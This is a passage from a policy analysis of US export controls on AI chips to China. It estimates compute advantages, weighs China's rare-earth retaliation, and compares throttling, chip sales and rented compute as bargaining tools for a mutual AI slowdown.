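Rhodium estimated how much compute China would have under two American policies. It compared the total AI compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Under a transactional policy, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling, restricts renting and withdraws the licenses for H200 exports. In both scenarios, the result in 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

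| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that without strict enforcement, the United States would have six or seven times China's compute in 2027, so enforcement would roughly double its advantage. By 2030, how fast Chinese chip factories expand could matter more than American policy. If they expand slowly, the United States would have 17 times China's compute with strict enforcement and five times without it. If they expand fast, it would have five times with enforcement and three times without.

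Critics of the controls think enforcement itself makes Chinese chipmaking grow faster. In the worst case for enforcement, chipmaking would grow slowly under the transactional policy and fast under strict enforcement. The advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, but in 2027 it would be much larger under enforcement. Someone who expects the most dangerous period within two years could accept that result, while someone planning for a decade of competition might not.

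Washington could also try to hold back Chinese chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection by Saif Khan's think tank that if the United States and its allies stopped selling chipmaking tools to China today, China could be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Ending these sales would mostly affect the later years of a long slowdown.

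Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably lead to an inconsistent mix of the two policies. This would also be bad for bargaining, since Washington would have neither the full effect of the controls nor a clear offer to lift them.

### Why compute doesn't convert directly into months

The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the compute advantage is worth 3.25 months, so going from a sixfold to a 12-fold advantage through strict enforcement would eventually add only 3.25 months to the lead, not double it. Parrack's figures suggest that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a country with half the chips would work about 29% more slowly for as long as the shortage lasts. The two methods give about the same loss after 11 months, but after two years the loss is seven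 months by Parrack's figures and still 3.25 months by the Institute's.

Rhodium's ratio also counts every AI chip in each country, while the lead depends on how much compute the best companies spend on research. Beijing could concentrate its scarce chips in one or two companies, while American companies divide their much larger supply among several competing laboratories and more than a billion users. Distillation would also reduce the effect of a shortage, unless the new defenses against it hold. If AI takes over more of the research, however, chips will increasingly substitute for researchers, and a chip shortage will cause longer delays than past data suggest.

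With those cautions, the window formula gives a rough estimate of how much controls could add to the window. The table uses Parrack's square-root relationship and assumes a seven-month lead, American companies working at half speed and no agreement. The last row assumes that enforcement halves Chinese compute and leaves American compute unchanged, which doubles the American advantage.

| Chinese compute | Chinese speed | Delay using the whole lead | Delay with three months in reserve |
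| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 7 months | 4 months |
| Loses all rented chips (two-fifths) | 0.77 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Halved | 0.71 | 17 months | 10 months |

If China lost its rented chips and could not replace them, the United States could gain, without Beijing's consent, about the year of delay that Amodei hopes for. An agreement that slowed China by a quarter gave almost the same result in the earlier example. But the window here would last more than two years, and the controls would have to hold throughout. China could use that time to build factories, find new smugglers and retaliate.

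### Retaliation with rare earths

China dominates the processing of rare earths, which are used in precision-guided missiles and drones. In April 2025, during Trump's trade war, it restricted exports, and shipments of rare-earth magnets fell by 74%. Sinica Podcast's *Not a Master Plan*, a conversation with the political scientists Gloria Xiong and Jessica Chen Weiss, raises the possibility that part of the drop was due to a bureaucratic backlog, because only about thirty officials handled the licenses.

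In October 2025, China went further and claimed authority over some goods made abroad, mirroring an American rule that covers foreign-made products built with American technology. The two governments soon agreed to a truce at Busan in South Korea. According to NDTV, China's use of rare earths as leverage made Trump back down from tariffs above 100% and stopped a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under US sanctions.

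These events are the best evidence that China can limit American controls. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" and that the American AI boom also depends on data center parts from China. Evan Medeiros, who advised Barack Obama on China, says Beijing prefers to squeeze supplies tied to American national security rather than the broader economy. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, he calls the present calm unstable, partly because neither government knows how much pressure the other will tolerate.

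China's leverage has limits. Local officials and companies shape what China mines and ships, so Beijing cannot simply turn supplies on and off, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China’s Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn’t As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*. Each cutoff also gives customers a reason to fund other suppliers, as Japan has done since a dispute in 2010. But building processing plants outside China takes years, and the pacing window may be much shorter.

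Beijing seems to take pressure on its AI companies more seriously than tariffs. In July 2026, it reacted mildly to new American tariffs but threatened "all necessary measures" if Washington penalized companies for distillation, according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*. The administration held off on those sanctions until at least September.

### Trading throttling for pacing

Salib and Goldstein would make export controls part of a bargain that their article's subtitle describes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing". The United States would threaten to throttle Chinese AI development and drop the threat if China agreed that both countries should pace themselves.

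They start from the prediction that China will refuse to stay in second place permanently. In their 2025 article on the joint laboratory, they noted that both competitors think the winner will "rule the world". If Chinese leaders believe this, a treaty that locks in the present order would require them to accept American dominance in exchange for a lower risk of accidents. If the United States is already slowing down, China can also refuse to sign and use the time to catch up.

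Throttling Chinese compute would make it less attractive for China to refuse a shared limit. Suppose again that American companies work at twice the old rate and Chinese companies at the old rate. Both governments are considering a shared limit at the old rate, and the United States threatens to halve Chinese compute if China refuses.

| China's decision | US speed | Chinese speed | Gap after a year |
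| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the limit | 1 | 1 | 7 months of progress |
| Refuses, and the US races without throttling | 2 | 1 | 19 months of progress |
| Refuses, and the US races and throttles | 2 | 0.71 | 22 months of progress |
| Refuses, and the US slows anyway without throttling | 0.5 | 1 | 1 month of progress |
| Refuses, and the US slows anyway but throttles | 0.5 | 0.71 | 5 months of progress |

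If American companies race, throttling adds only about three months to the gap with China. It matters more if Beijing expects them to slow down regardless of what China does. China could then almost catch up within a year without throttling by refusing the deal, but throttling would leave it much less to gain by waiting. The threat of throttling therefore works best if the United States wants to begin slowing before it has an agreement, as Lifland recommends.

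The threat could fail because Beijing might not believe it, given that Trump gave way in 2025 when rare-earth supplies fell. The United States would then have to choose between throttling at great expense and losing credibility. The threat could also fail if Chinese leaders believed it but preferred a larger gap to signing a treaty under pressure, especially if they expected their own chip factories to end the shortage by 2030.

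Washington might also be unable to keep its side of the bargain. Gulf News reports that bipartisan export-control bills are headed for the year-end defense legislation. A president can usually relax a rule his own officials made, but he might need new legislation to lift a control that Congress wrote into law. Beijing would have little reason to slow down in return for relief that the president could not deliver.

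Finally, throttling could work so well that it frightens China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to abuse a decisive AI advantage over its adversaries, who might otherwise start a preventive war. It finds that such a promise is very hard to make credible if adversaries are confident that the United States will gain that advantage and abuse it, but more useful if they are uncertain. A threat of throttling would therefore be safer if the United States explained what China could do to end the throttling and what it would not do with its own lead.

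### Offering chips instead

The opposite approach would be to give China more chips in exchange for restraint. The Trump administration has already traded chips, but for money. In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). It approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December and revised its licensing policy for such exports in January 2026. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little for the H200 and that China didn't want it.

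Beijing has avoided the H200 to help its own chipmakers, but Chinese companies have different interests. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud provider who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". An offer of chips would therefore appeal more to the companies that would have to slow down than to the officials who would sign the agreement.

Offering them would also shrink the United States' lead. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates that exports at the permitted maximum would raise China's total compute by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, that 3.5-fold increase would eventually reduce the US lead by almost six months. China would have to slow down a great deal to make up for this, and if it broke its promise,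 the United States could not take the chips back.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It argues that rising demand and widespread smuggling have made the controls hard to enforce. If so, chips are also a weaker offer, since Chinese companies will concede less for something they can already get illegally.

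Rented compute would be a better thing to trade. An American cloud provider can see how much capacity a customer uses and could cut off access the day inspectors found a violation. Moving Chinese customers to data centers in the United States, which ChinaTalk sees as a gap in the November rule, could become part of an agreement. Washington could restore access in stages as Chinese developers kept to the limits. The rule made this possible, because before it Chinese companies could rent almost as much compute as they liked and the United States had little to offer.

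Renting would still narrow the compute gap, and Beijing might not want its companies to depend on American providers during a dispute. But renting compares well with both selling chips and throttling, because the United States would not permanently give up its advantage and China would have something to lose by cheating.

### Whether hostile language closes the door

Some critics object mainly to how Amodei justifies the controls. Falcucci thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He accepts that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks that putting them at the center of a proposed partnership gives up political room in exchange for material leverage. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a shared threat, but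 acknowledges that the study was about public opinion, not the leaders who make decisions.

The effect on American opinion may be the larger problem. A Senate vote on a treaty would require support from people who have heard for years that Chinese progress is the main danger from AI. Catherine Thorbecke argues in a September 2026 Bloomberg column that American AI companies cite China as the reason they can't stop racing, although the fiercest pressure has come from one another. Voters who believe that China is the reason for going fast may see an agreement to slow down as a concession.

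Beijing's behavior supports the objection less. Xi agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel 12 days after Amodei's essay, and met Trump in Shenzhen three days after BIS released its rule on data centers. Harsh language didn't prevent nuclear agreements either. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and four years later signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. But China gave up very little by agreeing to talk, and Reagan had softened his language by the time he signed.

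Chinese leaders probably care more about the purpose of the controls than about Amodei's wording. Polite language won't make the controls acceptable to them if the aim is to keep China behind permanently. If the aim is a mutual slowdown, Washington could make that clear by naming the restrictions it would lift and what Chinese developers would have to do first.
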